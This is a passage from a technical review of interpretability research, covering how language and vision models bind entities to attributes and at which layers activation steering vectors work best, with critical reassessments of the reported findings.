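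Prakash and colleagues used two stories to test whether the last token's activation holds the answer word or a pointer to it. In one story, the answer is "coffee", the second drink mentioned. In the other, it is "tea", the first. They copied the activation from the tea story into the coffee story. If it held the word, the model should answer "tea". If it held a pointer to the first drink, the model should answer "beer", the first drink in the coffee story. The model answered "beer" when they patched any layer from 34 to 52 and "tea" when they patched layers after 56, so it must retrieve the word between those points.

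Similar swaps located the earlier steps. The source references were at the character and object tokens in layers 20–34, and the addresses and payloads were at the drink tokens in layers 33–38. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct showed the same mechanism. All the tests used short, regular stories that the model already answered correctly.

When Prakash and colleagues used BigToM, an existing set of more natural stories, they found the pointer to the answer at layers 33–51 and the answer itself after layer 59, close to their first results. But the pointer occupied quite different directions within the activations. An edit that works on one type of text may therefore need a new vector for another, even at the same layer and position.

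### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

A model that relies only on order should struggle with long lists, because neighbouring positions become hard to tell apart. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this with up to 20 facts and found that models combine order with two other ways of finding the answer. They patched the last token's activation, using texts designed so that each mechanism would produce a different answer.

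In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The activation from the second run could redirect the first in three ways:

- The **positional** mechanism retrieves by place in the list. Ann was second, so the answer becomes "jam", the second food in the original.
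- The **lexical** mechanism retrieves by the word in the question. That word was "Ann", so the answer becomes "ale", which Ann loves in the original.
- The **reflexive** mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer. The pointer was to "pie", so the answer becomes "pie".

The reflexive mechanism is useful for questions such as "Who loves tea?", because Tim's position comes before "tea" and so cannot hold information about tea. Instead, the model copies a pointer to "Tim" forwards to the position of "tea" and retrieves it from there when the question mentions tea. To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second run whose answer was "cod", a word missing from the original text. The activation copied from just before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", because the original text had no "cod" for the pointer to refer to, but the activation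 copied from one layer later did.

With 20 facts, the positional mechanism controlled the answer for the first and last places, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from nearby places in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues captured the mixture in a formula for the score of the item at place i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R].

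N is a bell curve centred on i_P, the place the positional mechanism selects, and is wider in the middle of the list. The brackets equal 1 at the places the lexical and reflexive mechanisms select, and 0 elsewhere. All the weights w except w_pos also depend on the place. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's answer probabilities, where 1 means identical. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than assuming every item was equally likely (0.50).

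The pattern held on two tasks in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and on all ten tasks in two of those models. The evidence about layers comes only from gemma-2-2b-it, on a task about objects in boxes. At the tokens in the list, the positional and lexical information was in layers 12–19, and the reflexive information was in layers 6–12.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also blocked attention from the last token to the object named in the question, such as "medicine" in "Which box is the medicine in?". Blocking it in layers 11–16 cut accuracy from 98% to 37%. Also blocking attention to the token after it cut accuracy to 8%, because some of the information had moved to that token. They don't name the model they used, but they relate its layers to those found in gemma-2-2b-it, so it was probably that model. These results shouldn't be assumed to hold for the other eight models.

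### The edit window

These layer ranges determine when someone can still change a binding. Say that an entity's token holds its tag from layer w onwards, and that a later position copies the tag in layers r to s. Replacing the activation at the entity's token has different effects at different depths:

- Before layer w there is no tag to replace, and the model will still write the original one.
- From layer w until the copying starts at r, the change reaches the later position in full.
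- Between r and s, the later position may already have copied part of the old tag.
- After s the change comes too late, because the later position keeps its old copy. The edit now has to be made at that position.

When gemma-2-2b-it answers the question about the medicine, information moves from "medicine" to the last token in layers 11–16. An edit meant to make the model look up a different object should therefore be in place at "medicine" and the following token before layer 11. After layer 16, the edit should be made at the last token, which in layers 16–18 holds the information used for retrieval. From layer 19, the last token holds the retrieved answer, so an edit there can still replace the answer but can no longer change which fact the model looks up.

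The reflexive mechanism adds an earlier transfer, from the list to the question's object. Blocking attention from that object to the matching token in the list was most effective in layers 8–12, where it cut accuracy to 6%. The reflexive pointer therefore reaches the question's object in layers 8–12 and the last token in layers 11–16. Editing the list before layer 8, the question's object between the two transfers, or the last token after them would redirect the pointer. The transfers overlap at layers 11 and 12, so an edit to the question's object may change only part of the signal.

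The table puts these windows next to those that Prakash and colleagues found in the larger model.

| Model | Position | What an edit changes | Layers | Normalised depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | Items in the list | Reflexive pointer | 6–12 | 0.24–0.48 |
| gemma-2-2b-it | Items in the list | Positional and lexical information | 12–19 | 0.48–0.76 |
| gemma-2-2b-it | Last token | Which item to retrieve | 16–18 | 0.64–0.72 |
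| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Characters and objects | Source references (drinks frozen) | 20–34 | 0.25–0.43 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Drinks | Address and payload | 33–38 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Last token | Which drink to retrieve | 34–52 | 0.43–0.66 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Last token | The answer itself | after 56 | above 0.71 |

Whether an edit works at a given layer depends on the token position. At layer 45 of the Llama model, an edit at the last token can still redirect retrieval, but the same edit at "coffee" comes too late. The shared steering band that Wang and colleagues propose, 0.48 to 0.74, begins just where edits at the drink tokens stop working. Edits at the last token work across a wider range of layers but affect only the current answer, whereas an edit to the address at "coffee" should also affect later questions about Carla's cup.

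Intervening at the right layers does not guarantee an effect, because the model may hold two copies of a reference that have to match. When Prakash and colleagues swapped the source references in layers 20–34, the answer changed only if they froze the activations at the drinks. Without the freeze, the swap changed both the addresses and the pointer, so they still matched in the same way and the model retrieved the same drink as before. A researcher who saw no change might wrongly conclude that these layers were not involved in binding.

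In another experiment, Prakash and colleagues added sentences that specified whether one character could see the other's actions, and tried to switch the model from "cannot see" to "can see". Patching the sentence worked in layers 10–23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In the roughly eight layers between, neither patch worked alone, but patching both places together did. Their explanation is that the sentence held one copy as the address and the later tokens held the other as the pointer, so changing only one left the pointer without a match. In the drinks story, a changed pointer could still match another drink.

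The right position also depends on what follows the pairs in the text. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave models a list of boxes and their contents, followed by an instruction to swap the contents of two boxes. The evidence suggests that the four Gemma and Llama models they tested keep the original pairs and apply the swap only when a question requires it, rather than rewriting their record of what each box contains. Suppose Box R had tag 0 and Box S, which held a sock, had tag 1. After the swap, a model asked about Box R looks for tag 1 and retrieves the sock from where the text first mentioned it.

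In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to reach an accuracy of 0.89 on this task, compared with 1.00 for the whole model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads. One group of these heads selects where to read. When Oh and Demberg replaced this group's attention pattern with the one from a prompt that called for a different position in the list, the score of the object at that position rose by 6.79. In a control where only the objects' names differed between the prompts, the score of the other prompt's object rose by 0.26, so the heads were passing on a location rather than a word.

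After a swap, patching the boxes' first mentions had little effect on the answer. The information about which box to use appeared from the swap instruction onwards, and patching had more effect at the final token than at the instruction's full stop. One would therefore intervene at the final token to change which box the model looks up, and edit the object's own token, which the model reads directly in later layers, to change what it finds in that box.

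## How vision models tie features to objects, and the errors they make

Objects in an image are less neatly separated than names in a text. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into a grid of square patches and treats each patch as a token, so one car may cover dozens of patches and share some of them with the car behind it. The model has to group the patches that show the same object. It also has to bind features, such as matching each colour to the right shape. A model could group a car's patches correctly and still assign the car the wrong colour.

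### Grouping patches into objects

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes on pairs of patches. Each probe takes the activations x and y of two patches at the same layer and estimates the probability that they belong to the same object, a relation called IsSameObject. Two of the forms they compared were

linear: σ(w·x + w·y + b)

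quadratic: σ(xᵀWy + b),

where w, W and b are learned and σ turns a number into a probability.

The linear form gives each patch a score and adds the two scores. Suppose patches of one car score +1 and patches of another car score −1. Two patches from the first car total 2, two from the second total −2, and one from each total 0. No single cut-off puts 2 and −2 on one side and 0 on the other. Multiplying the scores instead gives 1 for both matching pairs and −1 for the mixed pair, so a cut-off at 0 separates them. Attention also multiplies the activations of two positions (after applying learned weights), so a model could use information stored in this form directly.

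In DINOv2-Large, a ViT with 24 layers, the quadratic probe correctly classified 90.2% of patch pairs in a set of photographs. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%. The quadratic probe also beat one that classified each patch separately and compared the classes, so the signal contains more than each patch's class, such as "car". From the middle layers onwards, the quadratic probe outperformed the other probes, and it did best at layer 18.

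The signal depends on how the model was trained, as a comparison of four ViTs of the same size shows.

| Model | Training task | Best accuracy | Normalised depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Match different views of the same image | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Supervised ViT-Large | Name the main object | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-Large | Match images to captions | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-Large | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% | 0.13 |

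The best layers of the supervised model and CLIP don't mean much, because their accuracy hardly changed from layer to layer.

For DINOv2-Large, the most useful layer also depends on the objects. Li and colleagues tested it on an image of two identical red cars. The middle layers distinguished the cars, but later layers increasingly treated them as the same object. Probes for a patch's coordinates became markedly less accurate at layer 21, which suggests that the model discards position, the only information that can distinguish identical patches. The middle of the network is therefore a better place to read the signal for one of two identical cars, even though the probe does best on photographs at layer 18.

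To test whether the signal matters, Li and colleagues took the part of each activation that the probe reads at layer 18 and shuffled it among the patches. They retrained a simple classifier to outline the individual objects, and its score, which measures overlap with the true outlines, fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. The model's error on its own training task rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead gave each patch the average signal of its true object, the outlining score rose to 37.0%. The signal is probably useful to the model, but the shuffled part may also carry information about features. Li and colleagues don't claim to have shown that binding causes better performance.

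Models group patches partly by whether an outline continues smoothly from one patch to the next. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained quadratic probes on images of two identical blobs placed close together, so that colour and shape could not reveal which blob a patch came from. They broke up the outlines by rotating the patches or shuffling their positions. Across seven 12-layer models, the best accuracy was 90–99% with intact blobs and 81–87% with scrambled ones. The drop shows that smooth outlines help, but accuracy stayed well above the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so the models clearly have other cues too.

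Some attention heads specialise in this cue. Tartaglini and Lepori slid a patch on a blob's edge in and out of line with its neighbours, and found heads that gave the patch much more weight when the outline joined up. The weight dropped when they rotated the patch to break the outline. Most of these heads were in the first four layers. Disabling the five strongest generally reduced the probe's performance more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones, and often did so more selectively than disabling random heads. These heads therefore seem to help create the signal the probe detects. Tartaglini and Lepori call this evidence somewhat preliminary, and their main comparison uses whichever layer showed the most selective effect in each model.

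Their results also make the training methods harder to compare, because MAE did worst on the photographs but a smaller version of it scored 99.0% on the blobs, the highest of the seven models. Filling in hidden patches can evidently teach a model to group simple shapes, even if this doesn't carry over well to real scenes.

### Binding colours to shapes

Huang and colleagues, who defined binding information as what a representation holds about combinations of features beyond the features themselves, estimate it by training probes to predict which objects are in a scene. A probe's average loss, measured in bits, approximates the uncertainty that remains after reading the activations. The total information about the objects is then

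I(O; Z) ≈ H(O) − (probe's loss),

where H(O) is the uncertainty before reading anything. A poor probe has a higher loss, so this estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. To get the binding information alone, they subtract a similar estimate for the features.

The main test images each contained 18 objects, drawn from 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. H(O) was 39.9 bits. At the last layer of DINOv2-Large, a probe on all the patch tokens had a loss of 3.1 bits, so it recovered 36.8 bits, or 92.2%. The best probe on the summary token, an extra token that stands for the whole image, recovered 48.5%. The summary token represents every object in a single vector, while the patch tokens represent most objects separately.

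The type of probe also mattered. After Huang and colleagues subtracted the feature information, a linear probe on the summary token recovered only 0.8% of the binding information, while a quadratic probe recovered 37.9% and a deep network 42.4%. A layer sweep that relies on linear probes might easily find colours and shapes but miss how they are paired.

These experiments cover only the last layer, but Huang and colleagues also prove that the binding information in all the tokens together can't increase from one layer to the next. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so it can't add information about the image. If a probe fails at layer 5 and succeeds at layer 18, the later layers have made the information easier to read. A single token can still gain information, because attention may copy it from other tokens.

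### Position IDs in vision-language models

A vision-language model feeds the output of a ViT into a language model, which processes the image tokens together with the text. Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* that these models track objects by location. They showed a model several coloured shapes and asked it to complete a description that left one out. For example, given a picture of a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle, the model should complete "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a" with "green triangle".

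The model ties features to objects using position IDs, vectors that represent an object's location rather than its appearance. Three kinds of attention head handle these IDs. The layer numbers below are for Qwen2-VL, whose language model has 28 layers.

| Attention heads | What they do | Where they write | Layers | Normalised depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | Find the position ID of an object that the text describes | The words for that object | 12–16 | 0.44–0.59 |
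| ID selection | Choose the position ID of the object to describe next | Last token | 18–19 | 0.67–0.70 |
| Feature retrieval | Use the chosen ID to fetch the object's colour and shape from its patches | Last token | 20–27 | 0.74–1.00 |

Assouel and colleagues identified the selection heads by patching. Suppose an image shows an orange triangle on the left and a purple one on the right, and the text already mentions the orange one, so the next word should be "purple". In a second image the triangles are swapped. The answer is still "purple", but the purple triangle is now on the left. If a head at the last token holds the colour, copying its output from the second run into the first should change nothing. If it holds a location, the copied output will point to the left of the first image, and the model will repeat "orange". Copying the output of the selection heads pushed the model towards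 "orange", as expected if they hold a location.

They found the same three kinds of head in all seven models they tested, and editing the IDs redirected the answers. In realistic computer-generated pictures of two animals, they subtracted one animal's position ID and added the other's. With the best edit strength and number of heads, the model named the other animal's colour more than 79% of the time, whichever kind of head they edited. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) supports the idea that a few heads handle location. When a model had to draw a box around a described object, disabling a small set of heads made it misplace the box but didn't affect the format of its answer.

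Researchers can also edit the position IDs at the image patches. Attention selects which tokens to read from by comparing the current token's query vector with each available token's key vector, and the patches' keys contain the position IDs. In an earlier version of the work with the same title, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) swapped the IDs in two objects' keys and then asked for the colour of one object. When they made the swap in the last eight layers of Qwen2-VL, which contain the feature retrieval heads, the model gave the other object's colour 93–99% of the time. The swap worked far less well in the earlier layers or in all layers at once. Editing more layers can therefore work less well than editing only those that read the ID for the final answer.

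Position IDs don't always transfer between images. An ID taken from one arrangement of objects might point to the wrong object in another. In the Qwen models, the IDs mostly encode an object's position relative to the others, such as the lower right of a group, rather than its place in the whole picture. The LLaVA models showed this less clearly.

Binding errors often arise when the position IDs are weak. Qwen2-VL found the missing object in a grid of nine 99% of the time when every object had its own colour and shape, but 89% of the time when the objects shared three colours and three shapes. With 16 objects, accuracy fell from 79% to 59% when objects shared features. The position IDs were also less distinct when objects shared features. Assouel, Campbell and Webb replaced the last token's activation at layer 18 with an average from images whose objects didn't share features, chosen to match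 the missing object's location. This raised accuracy on the shared-feature grids to 94% with nine objects and 70% with 16, recovering about half of the lost accuracy.

The 2026 version repeats this test on four other models, replacing only the output of the selection heads. Accuracy rose by 4.6 to 11.1 percentage points, which closed about a tenth to a half of the gap. The edit did not change the image patches, so in the cases it fixed, the model must still have been able to find the right colours and shapes in them. Most of the gap remained in three of the four models, so weak selection is only part of the cause. The edit isn't a practical repair, because it requires knowing where the missing object is.

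### Steering what the model sees

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, tried to change the objects themselves. They built a concept vector for each of six colours in three models: Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. Their most reliable method was to average the activations of image tokens that show the concept, subtract the average over all concepts, and rescale the result to length 1. To turn colour A into colour B, they changed every image token h as follows:

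h′ = h − (h·v_A)v_A + (h·v_A)v_B.

The product h·v_A measures how much of A the token contains. The edit removes that amount of A and adds the same amount of B, so tokens without A don't change.

On photographs of single objects, such as a red rose, the models output the new colour 84.7% to 95.7% of the time. Savietto and colleagues also tried vectors from linear probes. The probes detected colours almost perfectly, but steering with the probes' vectors succeeded only 3.7% of the time in Qwen and Gemma. A direction that separates red images from others may not be the one the model uses to represent red. Shapes were harder to steer than colours, with success rates of 1.1% to 25.8% for the averaged vectors.

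All of this steering took place at the output of the vision component, before the first layer of the language model. The results show that an edit there can change a perceived colour, but not whether an edit at a later layer would work better.

A harder test is to change one object in a crowded image without changing the others. Savietto and colleagues made vectors for 36 combinations, such as "red square", and used them to try to turn object A into object B. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model then reported B, no longer reported A, and still reported a control object C. The averaged vectors succeeded 78.1% of the time in Qwen, 75.3% in Gemma and 35.9% in InternVL.

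But C never shared a colour or shape with A or B, which makes the test easier. The vectors for combinations behave much like sums of a colour and a shape. To see why this matters, suppose that all the colours and shapes are unit vectors at right angles, and that A is a red square and B a blue triangle. Then v_A = (red + square)/√2 and v_B = (blue + triangle)/√2. The edit turns a red square into a blue triangle exactly:

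red + square → blue + triangle.

It also changes a red circle elsewhere in the image, because the circle contains some of v_A:

red + circle → ½ red + ½ blue + circle − ½ square + ½ triangle.

Half of the circle's red has become blue. Savietto and colleagues included other objects that shared a feature with A but did not check whether the edit changed them. Editing only the patches that show A would be safer. The key swaps suggest that such local edits can work, although they change which object the model reads from and not how the object looks.

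### Overlapping vectors and errors

Savietto and colleagues argue that the overlap between concept vectors also causes mistakes. They asked the models questions like "Is there a purple heart in the image?" about scenes with up to about 40 objects. For each scene, they measured the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) between the target's vector and that of the most similar other object. As this similarity rose, the models more often missed targets that were present (correlations with accuracy of −0.90 to −0.97) and reported targets that were absent (−0.69 to −0.88).

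These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they are between averages over groups of trials, which hide much of the variation between individual trials. The vectors are also more similar whenever two objects share a colour or a shape, so the results may mean only that shared features make the task harder. To show that overlap is the cause, an experiment would have to change the overlap while keeping the objects the same.

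A second task separates the two explanations better. In it, the models chose which of several coloured squares was closest to a given colour. The similarity between concept vectors predicted a model's confidence better (correlations of 0.78 to 0.84) than the distance between hues did (0.60 to 0.66), but it was hardly better at predicting which square the model chose.

### How the predictions from human vision fare

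The first prediction was that single features become readable at earlier layers than combinations. None of these studies tests it properly, because none compares probes for colours, shapes and their pairings layer by layer. IsSameObject becomes easier to read towards the middle of DINOv2, but it concerns patches rather than pairs of features. The feature retrieval heads are in late layers, but this doesn't support the prediction either, because Savietto and colleagues could already detect combinations with about 98% accuracy or better before the language model's first layer, even though many images without the target had its colour on one object and its shape on another. The late layers of Qwen2-VL therefore look up a combination that the image tokens already contain.

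Some evidence supports the second prediction, that errors recombine features that are present. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model described one cell of a visual puzzle as "a triangle with an X inside", mixing parts of two neighbouring cells. Splitting the puzzle into separate images made such errors much rarer. The false reports of purple hearts are harder to interpret. A model might have combined the purple of a star with the shape of a blue heart, or simply mistaken the purple star for a heart. A yes-or-no question doesn't allow Treisman and Schmidt's comparison between conjunction errors and feature errors.

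Accuracy falls as objects become more numerous and more alike, consistent with the third prediction, but these studies don't count swaps separately from other errors. The experiments also don't test whether similarity matters most in the feature used as the cue, since the harder grids made both colours and shapes more alike.

Savietto and colleagues call the models' false reports illusory conjunctions and suggest that they arise because a model must process all the objects at once, whereas people can attend to them one at a time. So far, the resemblance to human errors is only in behaviour. Unlike the people in Treisman and Schmidt's experiments, the models had the whole image available throughout and no second task. Transformers also run many attention heads at once, so their attention does not correspond to the limited attention in Treisman's theory. The position IDs are a closer parallel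 to findings on human memory, in which people seem to remember the pairings but look up the wrong item.

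## The case for steering in the middle-to-late layers, before the model commits to an output

The binding experiments show where an edit can change which item a model looks up. A steering vector usually has a broader aim, such as making everything the model writes more joyful, and the oldest advice is to add it in the middle layers. In its strongest form, the argument is that the model must already have formed the concept, or the vector won't match anything later layers use, and that enough later layers must remain to act on the change. If models form and use concepts at similar relative depths, one band of layers should work for every concept, without separate measurements for each.

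*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) studied emotion vectors in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, and only the dose varies, from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000. Activation along the "terrified" vector did not differ systematically between the doses in early layers, but it was higher for the dangerous dose in later ones. The early layers had the number but had not yet combined it with the rest of the message. Steering there should be less precise, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that steering early layers made likely words that were less often related to the concept.

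*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a steering vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, keeping whatever the layers in between had computed from it. In all 14 cases, seven in a Qwen model and seven in a Llama model, this removed the steering effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. Much of the effect first survived when the vector was subtracted at layers 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama. A steering vector therefore has to stay in the residual stream until fairly late layers have used it.

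### Where the habit came from

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They took the difference between a model's activations on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added it while the model processed a third prompt. They wrote that the middle layers work best, as they expected from earlier research, but their sweep of GPT-2-XL doesn't fit this well. A vector for weddings already worked at the first of the model's 48 layers, worked best at layer 6 (a normalised depth of about 0.13), and became less effective at later layers. At layer 6, over 90% of the completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

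Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) provide better support for the habit in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They averaged the differences in activations over many pairs of examples and used the results to steer two Llama 2 chat models towards or away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. For all seven, steering had the strongest effect at similar depths, around layer 13 in the smaller model and usually layer 14 or 15 in the larger one, or about 0.36 to 0.42 of the way through. About a third of the way through the model, activations for answers that showed a behaviour separated from activations for answers that did not. The best layers therefore came soon after the concept had formed, as the argument predicts, but they were in the first half of the network.

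### The omni-modal experiments

Wang and colleagues place the band deeper. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o-4.5, three omni-modal models that process text, audio and images in one residual stream. They chose emotions as the concepts because all three kinds of input can express them. Their main dataset had 375 samples, 25 for each of five emotions in each kind of input.

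For each layer, they took the difference between the mean activations for samples of an emotion and for neutral samples, then removed the two directions in which the whole dataset varied most. They set the steering strength α relative to the length of the activation, which makes the comparison between layers fairer, because a vector of fixed length has less influence where activations are long. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), steering with sparse autoencoder features failed completely at layer 24 of a small Gemma-2 model, a depth of 0.92, and the researchers attribute this to the much longer activations there.

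The steered models continued neutral prompts, and a separate classifier estimated the probability that each continuation expressed the target emotion. The steering effect is the change in this probability. Wang and colleagues generated 16,800 texts with Qwen2.5-Omni, covering every layer, three emotions and two steering strengths. The effect peaked at layer 18 for joy (+0.194), layer 17 for anger (+0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (+0.040). It was close to zero in the first six layers and the last three.

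They also swept the other two models. The table gives the best layers with the normalised depth in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Probe-best layer | Steer-best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) |

The best layers for steering lie at relative depths between 0.48 and 0.74, while the best layers for probing range from 0.29 to 1.00. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance that a gap of at least five layers between the two peaks would show that reading and steering work best at different layers, and all three models had such a gap. They had also set an alternative test, a correlation below 0.30 between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers. No model met it; the correlations were 0.45, 0.55 and 0.36. In these models, then, the layer where probes are most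 accurate is a bad place to steer, but probe accuracy still partly predicts where steering works.

The probe is also unusual. For Qwen, the probe-best layer is where probes trained on audio or images did best on text, a harder task than reading text with probes trained on text. Other measures of readability may be better at identifying good steering layers. Hundia and colleagues found such layers by measuring how well the positive and negative activations separate.

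Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar difference between reading and steering in a much larger commercial model. They had Claude choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to calculate Elo ratings, as used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector at the words for an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. The correlation between these vectors' activity and the model's preferences barely changed from layer to layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. They suggest that attention heads in those layers read the emotion from the words for the activity. If so, steering in later layers is weaker for the same reason that an edit at "coffee" came too late in the binding experiments, which is that another position had already copied the information.

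### Steering before commitment

To explain why steering fails in the last layers, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Qwen2.5-Omni in 90 cases, 30 prompts for each of three emotions. Their measure of commitment was the layer at which the word for the target emotion first entered the 50 highest-ranked tokens. Three events followed in close order:

1. Steering had its largest effect at layer 19.
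2. Probe accuracy reached 95% of its maximum at layer 20.
3. The emotion word entered the top 50 at layer 23, the median over the 90 cases.

The word's median rank was around 10,000 up to layer 22, then jumped to first or second at layer 23. Wang and colleagues conclude that steering works best after the concept is stable but before the model has chosen a word. They argue that by layer 27 the model has made its choice and the vector can no longer change it.

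The order of the steering peak and the probe's saturation is uncertain. The same sweep put the overall steering peak at layer 18 with α = 0.08 and at layer 20 with α = 0.12, so at the higher strength it coincides with saturation. The model does commit to an output later, but that doesn't show that commitment makes steering ineffective. Layer 27 is the model's last layer, so no later layers could process a change there even if the model hadn't settled on a word. The logit-lens test also covered only one of the three models.

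### The two-factor formula

Wang and colleagues turn the two conditions into a formula for the steering effect at layer L:

steer(L) ∝ max(0, probe(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ).

Here probe(L) is the probe's accuracy at layer L, and L_max is the index of the last layer. The first factor is zero until the accuracy passes a threshold θ, then grows as the accuracy rises. The second is the number of remaining layers beyond a minimum of τ. The formula multiplies the two factors, so the result is positive only at layers where both are positive.

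Take an invented model with layers 0 to 27, in which probe accuracy rises in a straight line from 0.20 to 0.90. Set θ = 0.54 and τ = 0. The accuracy passes θ just after layer 13, and the product then rises and falls:

- Layer 14: (0.563 − 0.54) × 13 = 0.30
- Layer 20: (0.719 − 0.54) × 7 = 1.25
- Layer 26: (0.874 − 0.54) × 1 = 0.33

Layer 20 has the highest value. With a straight line like this one, the peak is always halfway between the point where accuracy passes θ and the point where the second factor reaches zero, which here is (13.1 + 27)/2, or about 20. The best layer for steering comes well before the layer where the probe is most accurate, even though higher probe accuracy increases the formula's value.

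The example also shows how flexible the formula is. With the same accuracy curve, θ = 0.24 would put the peak at layer 14 and θ = 0.80 at layer 25. Wang and colleagues fitted θ and τ separately to each model.

| Model | θ | τ | Predicted peak | Measured peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

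The first two successes are weak evidence because both θ and τ could be adjusted to match a single peak. The fitted values also differ in a way that is hard to explain. In Phi-4, τ = 14 implies that steering should have no effect from layer 17 onwards, only two layers after the measured peak, while in Qwen steering can have an effect at every layer but the last. A stronger test would fit θ and τ on some models and use the same values to predict the peaks of others.

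The failure on MiniCPM is more informative, because no choice of θ and τ could have avoided it. After the layer where probe accuracy peaks, accuracy is no higher and fewer layers remain, so the formula can't put the steering peak later than the probe peak. In MiniCPM, the measured steering peak came nine layers later. Wang and colleagues suggest a third factor, a model-specific minimum depth below which steering doesn't work. They leave open how to measure it independently, and a minimum chosen after seeing the steering peak would explain little.

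The second factor may also be too simple. It weights every remaining layer equally, but the experiment that added a vector and later subtracted it suggests that certain late layers produce most of the effect. The effect may depend on whether the vector is added before those layers, rather than on how many layers remain.

### How large the advantage is

The headline result of the omni-modal study is that steering in the middle-to-late layers is 26 times as strong as steering at the probe-best layer. The figure comes from this comparison in Qwen2.5-Omni, with 30 prompts and α = 0.12 throughout:

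| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval | Change with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

The 26-fold gap is between steering four layers and steering one. When only one layer is steered in each case, the gap is about 7-fold, and the interval for layer 18 just includes zero. Neither ratio means much, because both divide by an effect that is indistinguishable from zero. The differences are easier to interpret. Moving a single injection from layer 27 to layer 18 added 0.13 to the probability of joy, and going from layer 18 to all four layers added another 0.40. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to position, but measured by these differences, most of it came from steering more layers. One of the four, layer 10, is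 at a depth of 0.37, outside the band they recommend.

Intervening at several layers works better than intervening at one, plausibly because later layers correct an edit made at a single layer. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes a single-layer edit that shifted the model's activations at that layer but faded within a few layers, while an edit across a range of layers lasted to the output. Wang and colleagues steered pairs of layers and found that, for joy, 8 of 12 pairs had a larger effect than the sum of their two layers' separate effects. The strongest pairs lay mostly between layers 14 and 22. A comparison of steering at four middle layers with steering at four late ones is still missing.

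The full sweep of Qwen is better evidence about which layers to steer than the headline figure, because it tested one layer at a time, with 100 texts for each combination of layer, emotion and strength. The peak value of +0.194 for joy is probably a little too high, since it is the largest of 28 noisy measurements. But the effects were strongest in the middle-to-late layers and weakened towards both ends, a pattern unlikely to arise by chance.

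Most of this evidence concerns joy. When Wang and colleagues steered the four layers on 150 prompts and had GPT-5.5 judge the results, joy rose by 0.246, while sadness and anger rose by only 0.023 and 0.024.

The evidence from MiniCPM is weaker still. Steering four of its layers (14, 18, 22 and 27) changed the probability of joy by +0.022 (interval −0.064 to +0.122), compared with +0.415 for the same procedure in Phi-4. Two of those MiniCPM layers were close to its supposed best layer, 19, so that peak may be little more than the highest point of a nearly flat curve. Without MiniCPM, the band rests on two models, Phi-4 with a peak 0.48 of the way through its layers and Qwen with one at 0.74. Even if all three peaks are real, three points placed at random along a network's depth would fall this close together about one time in six.

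### Whether the band holds in other models

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran a larger test, steering four chat models on the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues used. He scanned every layer, then tried nine strengths at each of the nine layers around the best one. Across the settings he selected, steering changed the behaviour by an average of 0.124 on new test questions, while random vectors of equal length had almost no effect.

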